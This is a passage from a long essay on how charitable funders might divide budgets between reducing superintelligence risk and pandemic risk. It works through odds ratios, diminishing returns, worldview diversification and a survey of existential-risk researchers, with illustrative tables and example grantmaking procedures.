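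The comparison can reverse depending on which spending a funder counts. Suppose again that doubling the money spent on a danger removes 1% of its risk, and that smaller increases remove proportionally less. The table shows how much an extra $1 million spent on superintelligence risk raises humanity's overall chance of survival, compared with an extra $1 million spent on biosecurity. The pandemic risk is 3% throughout.

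| Money already spent each year | Superintelligence risk of 50% | Superintelligence risk of 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion on AI, $150 million on biosecurity | 5 to 1 | 1 to 2.5 |
| Same, but only a quarter of the AI money addresses superintelligence | 19 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| $1 billion on AI, $2 billion on biosecurity, including BARDA and BioShield | 65 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The worried funder prefers superintelligence in every row. The hopeful funder's choice depends on what counts as spending against each danger. Some of what BARDA pays for would help against a new pathogen, but an anthrax vaccine mostly shouldn't count as spending against extinction, so the last row probably overstates the case for superintelligence. The "quarter" is a guess, since Coefficient Giving doesn't divide its total that way.

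All six ratios assume that doubling the money does equally well against both dangers. That is the weakest assumption in the table.

### Masks, clean air and early detection

People can test pandemic defences now, an advantage that alignment research so far lacks. An engineer can use harmless particles the size of a dangerous pathogen to measure how many a mask or an air filter removes. The result also holds for pathogens that nobody has invented yet. Zaremba calls such defences "pathogen-agnostic", and the OpenAI Foundation plans to favour them. In April 2026, Coefficient Giving asked for proposals on protective equipment and clean air, in a notice that the blog Astral Codex Ten carried in *Open Thread 428*.

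The simplest textbook model of an epidemic shows how such defences combine. If each infected person initially infects three others and nothing is done, the disease eventually reaches about 94% of people. If cleaner air halves transmission, each person initially infects 1.5 others and the disease reaches about 58%. If masks halve transmission again, each person infects 0.75 others and the outbreak dies out. The second defence prevents more infections than the first, so returns increase rather than diminish. A funder who tested each defence separately could conclude that neither was worth much.

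Early detection gives people more time to use protections such as masks. If cases double every week, an outbreak found four weeks sooner is a sixteenth of the size. The gain could be much larger for a "stealth" pandemic, because people don't know to wear masks until someone detects the disease.

Philanthropists can't pay for all this themselves. If a reusable mask costs $30, equipping the 50 million people who supply food, water and electricity would cost $1.5 billion, ten times Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants so far this year. A grant might instead pay for a cheaper design, a trial in a few hospitals, or a campaign to get a government to buy the stockpile, though that campaign could fail for the same political reasons as any other.

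Spending on pandemic defenses is also less clearly linked to preventing extinction than to preventing deaths. Masks for essential workers would help keep food and power supplies from collapsing, which is one of the main ways a terrible pandemic could become an existential one. But masks would do little against mirror bacteria. Preventing their creation is probably also cheaper to fund than defending against them, since few scientists would have to agree not to make them.

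### Alignment theory as a long shot

Nobody can yet test alignment theory the way a filter can be tested, because the system it has to work on doesn't exist. The LessWrong post calls for technical work ambitious enough that it might apply "even to strongly superintelligent systems". Most such projects will presumably fail. The argument for funding them is that one success could remove more risk than everything else a grantmaker might support.

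Suppose spending $160 million, the size of the Resolution grant, on masks, cleaner air and detection would remove a twentieth of the 3% pandemic risk. Suppose also that an alignment theory would halve the risk from superintelligence if it arrived in time and companies used it. The theory grant is then the better choice for the worried funder if it has more than about a 0.3% chance of leading to that result, and for the hopeful funder if it has more than about a 4% chance.

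A 0.3% chance is a low threshold, and I expect many alignment researchers would think a well-run organization exceeds it. But hardly anyone could show that it does, or tell a 0.3% chance from a 4% one.

 The estimate depends on judgments about people and ideas, which is one reason funders who agree about the danger still choose different grants.

Funding mathematicians to work on AI safety might reduce the risk from unaligned superintelligence. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. That speed makes sense for a funder who expects powerful AI within a few years, but it leaves little time to find out whether mathematicians can solve the problems.

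### Getting AI to do the research

If AI systems can do alignment research, money becomes more useful, because a funder can buy computing time more easily than it can find another brilliant researcher. Coefficient Giving already encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets.

But the same systems can also speed up the work of making AI more capable. If alignment needs another 30 years at today's pace and superintelligence needs 10, making both kinds of research ten times as fast cuts those times to three years and one year, so superintelligence still comes first. In this example, alignment would come first only if automation sped it up more than three times as much as it sped up work on capabilities.

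Automated research may well improve AI capabilities more than alignment, because it works best where a computer can score the results. It is much easier to score whether a model got better at programming than whether a theory of alignment is right. Someone also has to check the work, and the system that produced it might have unintended goals. The LessWrong author therefore wants to fund efforts to direct automated researchers toward theory with properties that people can prove, instead of toward more small experiments. A proof is easier to check than an argument, although a correct proof can still rest on assumptions that don't describe the real system.

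### Paying for delay

Delay needs no theoretical breakthrough, but governments or companies would have to act against strong commercial and military incentives. Suppose a $10 million campaign raises the chance of a five-year delay by a tenth of a percentage point, and the delay would cut the worried funder's risk from 50% to 40%. The campaign then reduces expected risk by 0.01 percentage points, about twice what the same money would achieve through pandemic defences under the assumptions above. But nobody can observe such a small change in the chance of a delay, so the campaign would look the same as one that achieved nothing.

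In politics, the effect of a donation also depends on who gives it. Coefficient Giving points out that a conservative group benefits from having visibly conservative donors, and a European group from having European ones, so a dollar from the right person can do more than a dollar from the largest funder. Advocates may be scarce too. One campaigner estimates that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and argues that the ratio should be reversed. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but research on a policy achieves nothing if nobody persuades a legislator to adopt it.

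### Grants that speed up AI

A failed AI safety project can make the danger worse, rather than just wasting money as a failed mask project does. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, which later started much of the current AI race. It is hard to know how much the grant contributed, since OpenAI had other backers. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has said that uncertainty about whether a grant helps or harms comes up repeatedly in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's discussions.

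The LessWrong author applies this worry to several popular kinds of grant. Tests of dangerous capabilities can show developers what to improve. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may reveal enough to make models more powerful before it reveals enough to align them. Training programmes can end up supplying staff to AI companies.

Some of this is plausible, but the author offers reasons rather than measurements. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. The disagreement is about whether those alumni make the companies safer or merely faster, which the 80% figure doesn't measure.

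Even moderate doubt about whether a grant will lower or raise a risk greatly reduces its expected value. If a grant has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is 0.002 points, a fifth of what it would be if the funder were certain it would help. If the possible harm is twice as large as the possible benefit, the chance of helping has to exceed two-thirds before the grant is worth making. Biosecurity grants have a similar problem when they fund researchers to handle or describe dangerous pathogens, but not when they fund air filters.

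### Cyber attacks, weapons and lost jobs

Extra philanthropic money probably does least for general network security. Banks and large companies pay for their own, and the US government and OpenAI spend on a scale that few foundations can match. Zaremba thinks the gap is in organizations that matter to society but can't afford to adopt new defences quickly. Helping a small hospital could save lives but would barely affect existential risk, which depends more on the security of AI models and nuclear warning systems.

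A handful of military powers are the main obstacle to restricting autonomous weapons, and a larger campaign in friendly countries won't change that. Private meetings between American, Chinese and Russian specialists cost little by comparison and could help keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but they depend on governments that may not listen.

The OpenAI Foundation has a separate programme on jobs, which adds to an already crowded field. The loss of political power is a more neglected problem. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund sets aside $2–4 million for a "Freedom Track" on avoiding concentrations of authority, and another $2–4 million for a "Fairness Track" on using AI to help people with little power. A $1 million grant would be a large addition to either track, but a funder would have to find a project worth that much in a field that still lacks a concrete plan.

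### A survey of people who work on these risks

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked attendees where more effort should go. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from all causes, ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033, defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

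Respondents then rated whether each risk should get more or less effort "on the current margin", from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. "Better futures", meaning efforts to make the long-term future go well rather than just ensure survival, scored +0.51, and misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14.

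This is not evidence that the group considers misaligned AI unimportant, because someone can think it the largest danger and still believe that the next person should work on something else. The result is also very close to zero. If individual answers typically varied by about one point, chance could easily move the average of 59 people by 0.13.

The average combines two groups with opposite leanings. Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. This fits the earlier calculation, in which early arrival makes superintelligence matter more relative to everything else. A funder's timelines may therefore affect its choice of grants as much as its estimate of risk does.

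Respondents also picked up to three areas that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. One respondent wanted "much more" for a slowdown or pause, as a separate category. Another would spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because they thought national security agencies were likely to deal with it.

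When the organisers published the results, one reader objected that the invitations favoured a particular circle, which he guessed represented about 30% of thinking on these risks. He added that prominent members had circulated memos in favour of prioritising human takeover before attendees were polled on it. An organiser replied that attendees had voted up the popular memos, and that many had probably answered the poll before reading them. Another reader listed camps that the summit might underrepresent, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought that about half of those camps were decently represented.

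The survey question was also ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one risk meant less for another, and others may have imagined a growing one. A score of −0.14 means something different in each case. The survey also predates the attack on Hugging Face, which might have raised the score for misaligned AI, and most of Coefficient Giving's expansion this year, which might have lowered it.

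### When people are scarcer than money

In memos for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that AI safety lacks talent more than funding. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. In May 2026 it told job applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Newly rich AI company employees may provide much more money, but Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

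If a new research group needs a capable founder and $2 million a year, ten founders can use $20 million a year. Another $20 million can't be used until someone finds ten more founders. Higher salaries and training programmes can help, but slowly. Biosecurity also needs skilled people, but once a good mask design exists, a funder can spend a great deal on masks without hiring many scientists.

A critic of Coefficient Giving's account asked why, if money is so plentiful, good organizations still have gaps in their budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits temporary evaluators who direct millions within a month or two. One of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers explained that some organizations with gaps want to depend less on a single funder, some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and others are still waiting to be assessed.

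Outside donors can do a lot about the first and last of these. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving said it could typically recommend them grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant in AI safety. It was trying to attract donors at the time, and the figure may be out of date because its spending has since roughly tripled. If the figure is even roughly right, who gives the money matters about as much as some of the differences between risks in the table above.

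Limited staff time also explains why small projects go unfunded. A grantmaker who gives out $30 million in 2,000 working hours averages $15,000 an hour. Spending ten hours on a $50,000 application works out to only $5,000 an hour, so a large funder has reason to skip it even when it is good. Someone like the LessWrong author, who already knows the applicants and makes grants of that size, can fund it instead. The same reasoning applies to a small grant for testing air filters.

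## Dividing a budget between the risks

A grantmaker with $500,000 a year and a foundation with $1 billion can agree about every risk and still have good reason to divide their money differently. The grantmaker has too little money to change how much good the next dollar does in any field. The foundation has enough to change it, so the best cause for its first $100 million may be a poor use of its last $100 million.

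### Why a small donor should pick one cause

The economist Steven Landsburg argued in *Giving your all* (1997), a *Slate* column, that people who care only about the recipients should give everything to one charity. Suppose a donor plans to give $100 to CARE, an anti-poverty charity, and then $100 to the American Cancer Society, but first hears that a stranger has given $100 to CARE. She probably wouldn't skip CARE and give only to the cancer charity, since the stranger's $100 hardly changes how much CARE needs money. Her own first $100 hardly changes it either, so if CARE was the better choice for that $100, it is also the better choice for her second.

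*The one charity theorem*, a short informal proof, turns this into mathematics. When gifts are small, the good they do is close to a simple sum:

good done ≈ g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + gₙxₙ

Each x is the amount given to one charity, and each g is the good that charity does with its next dollar. The amounts have to add up to the budget, so the total good is highest when all the money goes to the charity with the largest g. Splitting would be just as good only if two charities tied for the largest g, which almost never happens.

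A donor who is unsure which cause is best should still give everything to the one with the highest expected good per dollar. If cause A has an equal chance of doing 10 units of good per dollar or none, and cause B certainly does 4, A averages 5, so the donor should fund only A.

Whether a gift is small depends on who receives it. A gift of $500,000 is a third of one percent of the $150 million that Coefficient Giving has committed to biosecurity this year, but it could be several times the yearly budget of a lone researcher, whose second $500,000 would do much less than the first. The theorem can therefore hold for a whole class of projects even if it fails for individual projects. This means a small funder can sensibly make a dozen grants within one cause. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* takes roughly this approach.

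The journalist Felix Salmon objected in *On giving to charity* that Landsburg treats the amount a person gives as fixed. Salmon supports public radio, although he thinks starving children need the money more, and points out that it would go off the air if everyone followed Landsburg. He also imagines giving his $1,000 for the year to cancer research just before a terrible earthquake in Honduras, and hopes he would find another $500 to give. The objection is fair for private donors, whose charity competes with their other spending, but it has little force for a grantmaker who distributes a fixed sum of someone else's money. The earthquake is a reason to switch causes when the facts change, and perhaps to keep some money back, but not to split the money beforehand.

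Landsburg suspects that many people diversify because they enjoy giving to several charities. Even these donors may have reason to look for the best charity. According to Econlib (2008), people who give to feel better about themselves will feel better only if they believe the donation improves the world.

Jeff Kaufman notes in *Diversity In Giving* that if every donor chose the same charity, it would soon have more money than it could use well. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* answers that donors would fill one charity's budget and then move to the next, so money would still reach many charities even if everyone gave to the best option. That works if donors can see what others have given. If a field can use another $20 million and a thousand donors each send it $50,000 in the same week, the extra $30 million will do little good. Kaufman wrote his post after a friend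 wondered whether people whose choices are correlated should split their gifts or choose partly at random.

### How a large funder's returns diminish

A large funder should start with the best cause and stay there until its next dollar would do as much good in a second cause. From then on it should fund both, dividing the money so that the next dollar does equal good in each. To turn this rule into percentages, the funder has to assume how quickly returns diminish. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the money in a field does the same amount of good.

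Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the reasoning in a series that includes *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). People can estimate roughly what it would cost to give every child a laptop, but not what it would cost to solve a problem of unknown difficulty, such as alignment. Suppose solving alignment could cost anything from $10 million to $100 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. Each of the four ranges then has a 25% chance of containing the true cost. Doubling total spending covers about 30% of a tenfold range on a logarithmic scale, so it adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion adds the same amount as going from $100 million to $200 million, but costs ten times as much.

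Cotton-Barratt extends this to fields with many different problems, where researchers tend to solve the cheap ones first. If he is right, spending that grows exponentially should produce steady progress, and US drug approvals have roughly followed that pattern. He presents the "law" as a first approximation and expects it to fail when a field is very young or nearly finished.

For two fields, the model is:

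total good = w₁ × log(m₁) + w₂ × log(m₂)

Here m is the money in each field, and w is a weight that measures how much good doubling that money does. The next dollar in a field is worth w/m. A sole funder does best by dividing the budget in proportion to the weights, so that w₁/m₁ equals w₂/m₂.

If doubling the money spent on each risk removes the same small fraction of it, the weights are the odds of each catastrophe, r/(1 − r), for the reason given when combining the risks. If the risk is 90% from superintelligence and 20% from the other sources, the odds are 36 to 1, so a sole funder would give superintelligence 97% of the budget and the other risks 3%. If the risks are 25% and 10%, the ratio is 3 to 1 and the shares are 75% and 25%.

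A sole funder should therefore spend something on the other risks, even if they put superintelligence at 90%. On a budget of $1 million, though, the 3% comes to $30,000, and finding a good biosecurity project could take more effort than the grant justifies. On a budget of $1 billion it comes to $30 million, enough to run a serious programme.

### Where the next dollar goes

Almost no grantmaker is the only funder in a field, so most need to compare each field's weight divided by the money already in it (w/m). Coefficient Giving is on track to commit about 6.7 times as much to AI safety this year as it has committed to biosecurity. If superintelligence outweighs biosecurity 36 to 1, the next dollar for superintelligence is worth 36/6.7, or 5.4 times as much as the next dollar for biosecurity. If the ratio is 3 to 1, the next biosecurity dollar is worth 2.2 times as much as the next superintelligence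 dollar, because biosecurity has a quarter of the combined weight but only about an eighth of the money.

A new funder should give to whichever field is furthest below its ideal share. With $1 billion already in AI and $150 million in biosecurity, a funder who believes in the 3-to-1 ratio should give the first $183 million to biosecurity, bringing that field to $333 million, and then split further money 75 to 25 between AI and biosecurity. A funder who believes in 36 to 1 should give the first $4.4 billion to superintelligence. If that funder has less than $4.4 billion, all of it should go to one cause, as Landsburg concludes.

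The ratio of 6.7 is uncertain, partly because the AI total is a projection for all of 2026, while the biosecurity total covers only part of the year. If it covers eight months, biosecurity funding at the same pace would reach $225 million by December, and the ratio would fall to 4.4, which would not change either choice. The ratio also uses Coefficient Giving's funding as a proxy for the whole field's. If only a quarter of its AI money addresses superintelligence, the ratio falls from 6.7 to 1.7, and even the funder with 3-to-1 odds should give the next dollar to superintelligence.

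The risks of 20% and 10% in the original examples cover more than pandemics, but comparing superintelligence with engineered pandemics alone gives similar odds ratios. The ratio is 32 to 1 for the worried funder's estimates of 50% and 3%, and 3.2 to 1 for Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3.3% for pandemics.

A funder can also run the model backwards to find the beliefs that would justify a given split. If Coefficient Giving were the only funder and both fields were equally tractable, a ratio of 6.7 would fit someone who put the risk from pandemics at 3% and the risk from superintelligence at 17%. Coefficient Giving doesn't claim to have used such a calculation, but it is a useful way to check whether a funder's spending matches its stated views.

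Returns may not be logarithmic in fields this young. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Suppose returns to money follow a square root, and equal spending on the two fields would do three times as much good in superintelligence. A sole funder would then divide the budget in proportion to the squares of the weights (9 to 1), giving superintelligence 90%. The next dollar would do about 1.2 times as much good in superintelligence as in the other field (3/√6.7), whereas with logarithmic returns it would do less.

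A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* calls the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting assumption for people who know little about the problem. When COVID-19 appeared, increasing vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have paid to supply the world. Returns in parts of biosecurity are similarly uneven, so a funder who knows what a mask stockpile costs should use the real costs instead of the logarithmic model.

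### How much tractability would change the answer

Equal tractability is the assumption that most deserves testing. If a doubling of money removes t times as large a fraction of the superintelligence risk as of the pandemic risk, the comparison becomes:

value of next superintelligence dollar ÷ value of next biosecurity dollar = odds ratio × t ÷ funding ratio

The break-even value of t is the funding ratio divided by the odds ratio. If the odds ratio is 36 to 1, the break-even value is 0.19, so the next dollar should go to superintelligence unless progress on it is more than 5.4 times harder. If the odds ratio is 3 to 1, the next dollar should go to superintelligence only if it is more than 2.2 times as tractable.

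| Tractability of superintelligence compared with biosecurity | Sole funder's share for superintelligence, at 36 to 1 | Value of next dollar, at 36 to 1 | Sole funder's share for superintelligence, at 3 to 1 | Value of next dollar, at 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 78% | 1 to 1.9 | 23% | 1 to 22 |
| Equal | 97% | 5.4 to 1 | 75% | 1 to 2.2 |
| Ten times | 99.7% | 54 to 1 | 97% | 4.5 to 1 |

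A tenfold difference is large but possible. In the tractability post, a typical problem has a 10% chance of being solved when its resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousand times the resources, for the same chance. The post argues that few problems are that hard unless nobody has a plan for solving them. Alignment might be an exception. A commenter on the post says that MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, saw no promising approach to the core problem. People who fear superintelligence because they see no promising approach either should use a low t for technical research, and perhaps a higher one for work aimed at delay.

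A single best guess for t can also mislead. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that uncertainty about tractability makes the value of the next dollar just as uncertain. Suppose there is a 90% chance that superintelligence is a tenth as tractable as biosecurity and a 10% chance that it is ten times as tractable. At the most likely value, 0.1, the next dollar would go to biosecurity even at 36 to 1. At the average, 1.09, a dollar spent on superintelligence is almost six times as valuable as one spent on biosecurity. A donor who expects alignment research to fail can therefore still have good reason to fund it, provided the 10% is an honest estimate.

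Averages for whole fields matter less to a donor who knows a particular project well. Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, advises donors to use local knowledge, because large funders have probably already funded the best opportunities that outsiders can easily recognize. If a donor with 36-to-1 odds knows a biosecurity team that is ten times as cost-effective as the field's next-best use of money, and knows no comparable team in alignment, the donor should fund the biosecurity team. Zvi also warns against thinking only about the next dollar. If funders pay only for work that would otherwise collapse, organizations have a reason to leave their best work without secure funding and spend their secure money on something else.

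### Diversifying between worldviews

Open Philanthropy split its money among causes for years even though some of its staff could name one they thought was best. Karnofsky (2016) explained why in *Worldview Diversification*. By a worldview he meant a set of highly debatable beliefs that favors one kind of giving. For example, someone who values a year of a chicken's life as much as a year of a human's would conclude that campaigns against cages do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. Someone who thinks chickens don't suffer in a way that matters would conclude that these campaigns do no good.

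His case rests partly on diminishing returns. He guessed that once a cause received tens of millions of dollars a year, giving it ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a normal budget does 5 units of good under the best of ten worldviews and 1 unit under each of the other nine. Giving each worldview a normal budget then does 14 units of good, compared with 10 from putting all ten budgets into the best one.

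An unequal split does better still. If ten times the money always does twice the good, even for small budgets, the best worldview should get 53% of the money and each of the others about 5%, for a total of 15.7 units of good. If the best worldview were nine times as good as each of the others, concentrating on it would do 18 units of good, the same as an equal split, while the best unequal split would do about 22.6. At higher ratios, concentration beats an equal split but still does less good than the best unequal split. That gap shrinks slowly, falling below 1% at a ratio of about 100 to 1.

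Some months before Karnofsky's post, *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?* (Dickens, 2016) argued that returns in the best causes probably don't diminish fast enough to justify spreading money across many, so even a large foundation should fund only a few causes and learn from experience when each can't use more money well. Coefficient Giving's AI spending gives this argument some support. It has grown to many times the level at which Karnofsky expected strongly diminishing returns, and staff still report finding more projects worth funding. But the field has grown too, so returns may now start to diminish at a higher level of spending.

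Karnofsky limits his argument to large funders. He does not think it makes sense for someone who gives $100,000 a year, or for someone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. It therefore doesn't apply to a funder who is nearly certain that work on superintelligence is far better than the alternatives, whatever the size of the budget.

His examples also compare causes that appeal to very different values, such as animal welfare and global health. Preventing unaligned superintelligence and preventing extinction-level pandemics appeal to much the same values, and funders mostly disagree about them because they expect different things to happen. Differing predictions can in principle be averaged into a single estimate. If a foundation thinks there's an even chance that superintelligence carries a 50% risk or a 7.5% risk, it should generally calculate each grant's expected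 benefit across both possibilities before dividing the money, instead of giving each possibility half the budget.

### When the funder is unsure what matters

Moral uncertainty is harder to average, because different moral views don't share a unit. Suppose a funder gives 60% credence to a view that counts future generations and 40% to a view that counts only people now alive. A superintelligence grant is worth 5 units on the first view and 1 on the second, while a biosecurity grant is worth 1 and 4. Weighting by credence gives superintelligence 3.4 and biosecurity 2.2. But this calculation assumes, without justification, that a unit means the same amount on both views. If one unit on the second view equals ten on the first, the totals become 7 for superintelligence and 16.6 for biosecurity.

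Dividing the budget 60 to 40 avoids choosing an exchange rate. Karnofsky (2018) proposed something like this in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, with separate "buckets" of money for different worldviews. Spending each share according to its own view can also be better than funding one grant that satisfies everybody. If a compromise grant does 4 units of good according to each view, while a specialised grant does 10 according to one view and none according to the other, splitting the money equally between two specialised grants, one for each view, does 5 according to both.

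Dividing a budget by credence ignores how much is at stake on each view. A view on which two grants are almost equally good gets as much influence per percentage point of credence as a view on which one grant is a thousand times better. Karnofsky's 2018 proposal helps by also considering the "total value at stake" according to each worldview, but comparing those totals brings back the problem of the exchange rate. This problem has no settled answer, and a funder who splits for moral reasons should say how it chose the shares.

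Another argument for splitting a budget starts from a hypothetical deal between people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more money than the others should put some of it into everyone's favourite causes. Under Karnofsky's guess about returns, someone with a huge budget who gave nine-tenths of it to the others' causes would lose only half of what they could have achieved by their own values, while the others would gain a great deal. One objection is that nobody made this deal. Even if people accept the argument, the deal applies to those with very large budgets, so a grantmaker with $500,000 would owe little under it.

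### Small grants as a way of learning

A funder may also give to a second cause to learn about it. Suppose a foundation spends $100 million a year on superintelligence and thinks biosecurity does half as much good per dollar. If it moves $3 million to biosecurity, it loses the equivalent of $1.5 million in superintelligence work. If it has a 5% chance of learning that biosecurity does twice as much good per dollar as superintelligence work, and would then move the next year's whole budget, the expected gain is equivalent to about $5 million in superintelligence work. Diminishing returns in biosecurity would lower that gain, and better choices in later years would raise it.

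A donor with $50,000 a year could use the same percentages, but a $1,500 grant is unlikely to teach anyone much. Small donors can learn at almost no cost by reading what larger funders publish or talking to people in the field. A large funder may learn its most valuable lessons by having staff who know the subject. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, with a few others informed enough to challenge them, and rapidly diminishing returns after that. Those staff would let a foundation increase its grants quickly if its views changed.

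*Philanthropic diversification*, an Effective Altruism Forum article, lists new evidence as a reason to split a budget. But the prospect of new evidence supports splitting now only if the grants themselves produce it. Otherwise, it is a reason to be ready to switch. Grants against existential risk often produce very little evidence. Karnofsky suggested that a funder with ten long-shot causes could at least hope to see one succeed. If each had a 20% chance of visible success, the chance of at least one would be 89%. But a foundation can't tell a catastrophe its grant prevented from one that was never going to happen, so it might learn no more about its judgment from biosecurity grants meant to prevent extinction than from alignment grants. It would learn more from grants whose intermediate results it can measure, such as whether a new air filter works.

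### Distrusting a ratio of 36 to 1

Very large ratios deserve suspicion because they are more likely to come from errors than from real differences. The highest of many uncertain estimates is often the one with the largest upward error. Karnofsky responded by treating the worldviews he found plausible as "in the same ballpark of expected value", partly because some intelligent people know the arguments for each one and still reject it.

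A funder can roughly correct the estimate of 36 to 1 by averaging it with what they expected before seeing any estimates. If they expected the two causes to be about equally important, and trust that expectation as much as the estimate, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 6 to 1, the square root of 36. A sole funder would then give superintelligence 86% of the budget instead of 97%. But AI already has 6.7 times as much money as biosecurity, so the next dollar would do slightly more good in biosecurity.

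This adjustment may be too large. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty restores some of the lost advantage, because the benefit of superintelligence work could be many times larger than expected but can't fall below zero if the work does no harm. The assumption that all causes start out equal is also debatable, since someone with good evidence that companies are building systems they can't control has little reason to make it. For a small donor, distrust of the estimate matters only if it changes which cause ranks first. If it reduces the ratio from 36:1 to 10:1, the donor still gives everything to the best cause.

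### Risk to the funder's record and risk to the world

Investors diversify because losing everything would hurt them much more than doubling their money would help. Some donors reason the same way and prefer a mixture of grants that will almost certainly achieve something. Suppose one grant has a 1% chance of lowering existential risk by a full percentage point, and another is certain to lower it by 0.005 points. The first grant will probably achieve nothing, but it lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.01 points, twice as much as the second. A donor who picks the second grant can be sure of having achieved something, but leaves everyone else at greater risk.

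*Should we give to more than one charity?* (Snowden 2019) discusses the philosopher Lara Buchak, whose work in decision theory defends some kinds of risk aversion. Snowden argues that choices about one's own life differ from choices about other people's, and that a donor should maximize the expected welfare of others. He thinks the most persuasive reasons for splitting donations between charities apply to large grantmaking institutions.

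For existential risk, a donor can accept much of Buchak's side of the argument and still choose the long shot. If the only possible outcomes are that humanity keeps its prospects or loses them, even a very cautious donor should want to maximize the chance of keeping them. A hedge also has to be useful when the main bet fails, and a good pandemic defence is no use if an AI takeover has already killed everyone. A donor who is cautious about how the world turns out could have reason to prioritize preventing extinction, the worst outcome, over preventing smaller disasters, but not to split money between two ways of preventing extinction.

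### A procedure, with three examples

A funder can turn all this into a few steps:

1. Estimate each existential risk over the same period, without assuming that somebody builds superintelligence, and convert each estimate to odds.
2. Multiply the odds by the average tractability of the work, and divide by the money others already spend on that particular risk.
3. If the budget is too small to change the order, give all of it to the cause with the highest result.
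4. Otherwise, fund the leading cause until another catches up, then keep the value of the next dollar equal in both.
5. Change each doubtful number by a factor of three and see whether the answer changes. If it does, spend some time on that number before spending the money.
6. Add a small grant for learning only if its results could redirect a much larger sum.

The table applies the first four steps to three funders, who all start with $1 billion in AI safety and $150 million in biosecurity and assume equal tractability. The near-certain funder, who resembles the LessWrong author, sees a 95% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence and an 80% chance that somebody does. The 20% is that funder's total for all four other risks, so treating it as pandemic risk favors biosecurity. The large funder uses Ord's estimates and treats all of his AI risk as risk from unaligned superintelligence.

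| Funder and annual budget | Superintelligence risk and other risk | Odds ratio | Best division | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain, $500,000 | 76% and 20% | 13 to 1 | All to superintelligence | Superintelligence work is less than about half as tractable as biosecurity |
| Hopeful, $5 million | 7.5% and 3% | 2.6 to 1 | All to biosecurity | Superintelligence work is more than 2.5 times as tractable |
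| Ord's estimates, $1 billion | 10% and 3.3% | 3.2 to 1 | About $640 million to superintelligence and $360 million to biosecurity | All to superintelligence if it is over 4 times as tractable; all to biosecurity if it is about a quarter as tractable or less |

The hopeful funder's answer is the least robust, because it reverses if only a quarter of the existing AI money addresses superintelligence, in which case the whole $5 million should move. That funder would probably gain more from spending a week finding out what the AI money pays for than from trying again to decide whether the risk is 7.5% or 10%.

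## Choosing grants under a narrow mandate, and knowing when to revise it

Two funders can both rank superintelligence first and still fund few of the same grantees. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, posted in August 2026, describes one small funder's choices in detail. The author wants to fund technical ideas ambitious enough to work on a system far more capable than its makers, attempts to delay such a system, and courses or other materials that explain superintelligence rather than AI risk in general. The author would also fund preparations that help theorists make good use of the extra years if superintelligence arrives late.

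The grantmaker trusts people more than written proposals. Most grants go to someone the grantmaker has seen do good work, usually after at least a short call, and the grantmaker then acts as a mentor. A highly competent person with no plan can get money to spend time finding one. Each grant is less than $50,000, so a bad guess doesn't cost much.

Small grants sometimes lead to larger projects. Manifund, a platform on which individual "regrantors" give away other people's money, lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,400. *Regranting in 2026* describes a grant that paid for a researcher to spend five weeks studying AI consciousness. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Another grant gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, an interpretability tool. Manifund chose these examples, and raising money later doesn't show that a project reduced risk. The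 LessWrong author would probably have declined both grants, so they are better evidence for small grants in general than for a narrow mandate.

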